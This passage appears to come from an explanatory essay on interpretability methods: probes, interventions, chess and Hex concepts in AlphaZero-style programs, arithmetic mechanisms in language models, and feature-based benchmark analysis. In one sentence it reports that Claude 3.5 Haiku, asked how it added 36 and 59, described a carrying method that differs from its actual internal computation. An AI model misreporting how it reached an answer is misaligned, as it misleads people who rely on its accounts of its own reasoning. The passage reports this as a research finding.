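$$P(\text{capture possible}) = \sigma(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_d z_d + b)$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_d$ are the layer's numbers, the $w$s are the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the probe does well on positions it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about queen captures in a simple form.

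The probe's simple form matters because the board already determines whether the queen can be taken, and no layer contains more information about the position than the board. A powerful enough probe could work out the answer from the board alone, so its success would not show what the network had learned. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and run controls, such as training the same probe on the raw board or on random labels.

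A successful probe still doesn't show that the network uses the information. The probe may have found something that tends to accompany the concept. The network may also carry the information without using it. Dai and Fan, for example, found that early layers contained information about the number of letters, but this information didn't reach the answer.

### Changing the activity

An intervention directly tests whether a system uses a concept, by changing the internal activity and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They identified features (patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable subject) for Texas and California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated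 the California ones, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't have switched to Sacramento.

Researchers can also knock out part of a network, by setting its activity to zero or to its average, or copy in activity from another prompt. Such changes can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. Comparing the result with that of an equally large change to randomly chosen neurons helps rule this out.

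Changing the input instead is also difficult, because changing one concept often changes another. Suppose a rook could take a queen that is shielding its own king. Moving the queen out of the rook's path removes the threat to the queen but puts the king in check.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so it couldn't have copied its concepts from people. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed all 20 layers of its main network at many points during a million steps of training. The concepts they looked for included the components of Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety, and 116 others, such as forks and pins. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games.

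The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from a few of these concepts. They gave Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training. Before seeing the other results, he described how the versions' play differed.

| Training steps | Measurements | Kramnik's assessment |
|---|---|---|
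| 16,000 | The value of the pieces starts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation | Crude understanding of what pieces are worth |
| 32,000 | Many concepts start to become readable; king safety, threats and mobility start to predict the evaluation | Solid grasp of what pieces are worth |
| 64,000 | A probe explains over 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score | Better understanding of king safety |
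| 128,000 | The implied piece values are close to those in chess books | Much better at judging which attacks will succeed |

In games from selected openings, the version at 64,000 steps was about 350 rating points stronger than the one at 32,000. The rating difference doesn't show what the program learned in between, but Kramnik's comments and the probes both suggest that it included king safety.

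In all 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors in White's favour, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search will find them, but AlphaZero's network seems to have already taken them into account.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlations. They didn't change the king-safety signal and check whether AlphaZero then defended its king worse. Their probes also covered only concepts that people had already defined. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead searched AlphaZero's activity for concepts that don't appear in human games, and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn these concepts by studying example positions.

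### What a Hex program represents and what it can play

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. One basic concept is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces can be connected through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't separate the pieces.

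Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on nine concepts that beginners learn. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards and trained probes to tell whether the concept's pattern was present. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. They subtracted the accuracy of probes trained on these scrambled boards from the accuracy of the original probes.

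They also set up 100 boards for each concept to test whether the program could use it. On the bridge boards, the opponent plays in one of the two empty cells, and the program loses unless it replies in the other.

By the end of training, the program could use every concept that helps to connect pieces. Its play began to improve about halfway through, before the accuracy of the probes did. Lovering and colleagues think that search finds the winning replies first, and that the network learns the patterns later because it is trained to imitate the search. Someone who only probed the network at the halfway point would have underestimated what the program could do.

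The program did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. At the end of training it still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests, and the probes for dead-cell concepts were also less accurate. A wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided, so the program's win rate barely reflects this weakness.

A program that only knew how to block winning chains might have passed many of the tests of connecting concepts, because in all of them the opponent was about to complete such a chain. Lovering and colleagues also didn't intervene on the network, so they couldn't show that the patterns their probes detected caused the program's moves.

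### How language models add

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models solve problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out the steps. They copied activity from an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, into one part of the network at a time and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few components carry the numbers to the final position, and neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for this last step.

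Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. The total score of a possible answer $r$ is roughly

$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_n a_n\,v_n(r)$$

where $a_n$ is how active neuron $n$ is on this problem and $v_n(r)$ is how strongly it favours $r$. Vague rules can add up to an exact answer. Suppose one neuron favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by three. Only 158 satisfies all three, and it is the right answer.

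Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Enough rules applied to the problems that the model got wrong, but they gave the right answer slightly less support.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

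If the rough estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the model would have been wrong by exactly ten. So a mechanism like this should sometimes produce answers with the right last digit and a wrong digit further left. GPT-5.2's wrong answer to 127 × 82 fits that pattern, although it involves a different model and operation.

Researchers don't agree on how language models do arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by combining rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock face. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding as an open problem.

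### Carrying as an estimate

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B does longer sums, adding three ten-digit numbers. They argue that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the quantity passed to the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

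A small error in estimating 1.51 is harmless, but the same error could turn 1.98 into 2. If $\delta$ is the part after the decimal point and the model's estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{s}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. With $s$ at about 0.05, this formula explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors, which were most common when the quantity was close to a whole number. An intervention supported the account. When the researchers pushed the activity towards a higher or lower carry, the model's output digit changed, and it took a smaller push in cases that were already near a boundary.

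They also used probes to correct the model. One probe read the column's total and another the carry, and they replaced digits that didn't match these readings. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. The carry was the main weakness, since in a variant of the method, supplying the true carry instead of the probe's estimate gave 96.0%, while supplying the true column total gave only 90.5%.

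The school method doesn't have this weakness, because it works out each carry in its own column. In 473,628 + 526,372, every column after the first adds up to 9, so the carry from the first column continues all the way to the front. The quantity passed to the last column is exactly 1, so if the formula applied to this sum, the model would miss that carry about half the time.

### Does this amount to the concept of addition?

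As with any unfamiliar method, what matters is how widely this one works and what the model can do with the result.

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its addition features even when the text contains no written sum. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the end time of an astronomical measurement, and when it predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

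Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They found a small shared set, and disabling it severely damaged performance in all three formats. Yet Llama 3 8B solved 97% of 2,520 multiplications written as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems.

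The researchers then took problems that the model had solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of the shared neurons and not from separate mechanisms. That seems plausible, but the copied activity came from late layers where the answer was already forming, so the copying may have supplied the answer instead of restoring the model's ability to work it out.

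On balance, these models seem to have the concept of addition over a limited range. They use it in varied contexts, but they make errors even on numbers below 1,000 when they don't write out their working, and at least one has trouble with long carries. Studying the mechanism, unlike measuring average accuracy, also gives a tester a good idea of which sums to try.

### Finding gaps through a model's own features

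Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal features to break down a benchmark average in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*. Their method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity using a few of many thousands of features. A language model labels each feature based on texts that activate it.

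The method has four steps:

1. Run every benchmark question through the model and record how active each feature is, averaged over the question's tokens. Call this $s_{c,i}$ for feature $c$ and question $i$.
2. Add up each feature's activity over the benchmark and divide by the average feature's total. A result of 1 means average coverage, and 0 means that the benchmark never activates the feature.
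3. Calculate the model's average mark, giving more weight to questions on which the feature is more active:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

4. Average the results over several benchmarks, with equal weight for each, and look for features with low coverage or low scores.

Here $m_i$ is the model's mark on question $i$, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gets three of four questions right. A feature for palindromes has an activity of 0.2 on one of the questions the model got right, 0.8 on the one the model got wrong, and zero on the other two. The model's average is 75%, but its score for palindromes is 20%.

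Bohacek and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary of more than 45,000 features and ten benchmarks. Together, the benchmarks missed 314 features, including some for explaining why an assistant needs more information. Nine of the ten each missed at least 30% of the features, though most features are irrelevant to any one benchmark. The features on which the model scored worst included those for politely refusing requests, dates and times, palindromes and the addition sign.

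The model's scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random fifth of the questions each time (the standard deviation was 0.014). But even a stable low score doesn't show that the model lacks the concept named in a feature's label. The feature may be active mainly on difficult questions, which would lower its score even if the model understood the concept perfectly. A question can also mention a subject without testing it. For example, one low-scoring feature concerns cooking times in recipes, but a model could fail a question that mentions a cooking time for many reasons other than misunderstanding cooking times.

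The method is therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding whether a system has a concept. A tester who sees a low score for palindromes can then check with minimal pairs about palindromes.

### Wrong labels and missing signals

Labels for features are interpretations, and they can be too narrow or too broad. One of the ten features with the highest coverage in Bohacek and colleagues' benchmarks was labelled as English Premier League football, especially Manchester teams. Eight of the ten benchmarks test mathematics, reasoning or social bias, so either one of the other two contains a lot of football or the feature responds to something more general. Another feature was labelled as adjusting the contrast of images, although the model handles only text. That feature turned out to respond to image metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials.

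Lindsey and colleagues also call their labels very rough. Their tools gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The two paths for 36 + 59 are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add this way, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

Methods based on features can also miss the most serious gaps. If a model has no representation of a concept, no feature will stand for it, so the concept can't appear in a list of low scores. KataGo, for example, may have no feature for a ring that is short of liberties.

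A failed probe also doesn't prove that a concept is absent. The information may be in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. In AlphaZero, probes for threats worked best in the early layers and much worse in later ones, perhaps because the network had already used the information or had encoded it in a more complex way. McGrath and colleagues also limited their probes to a small part of each layer's activity, so a concept spread across the whole board could look weaker than it was. A more flexible probe might find such a concept, but it could also more easily compute the answer itself.
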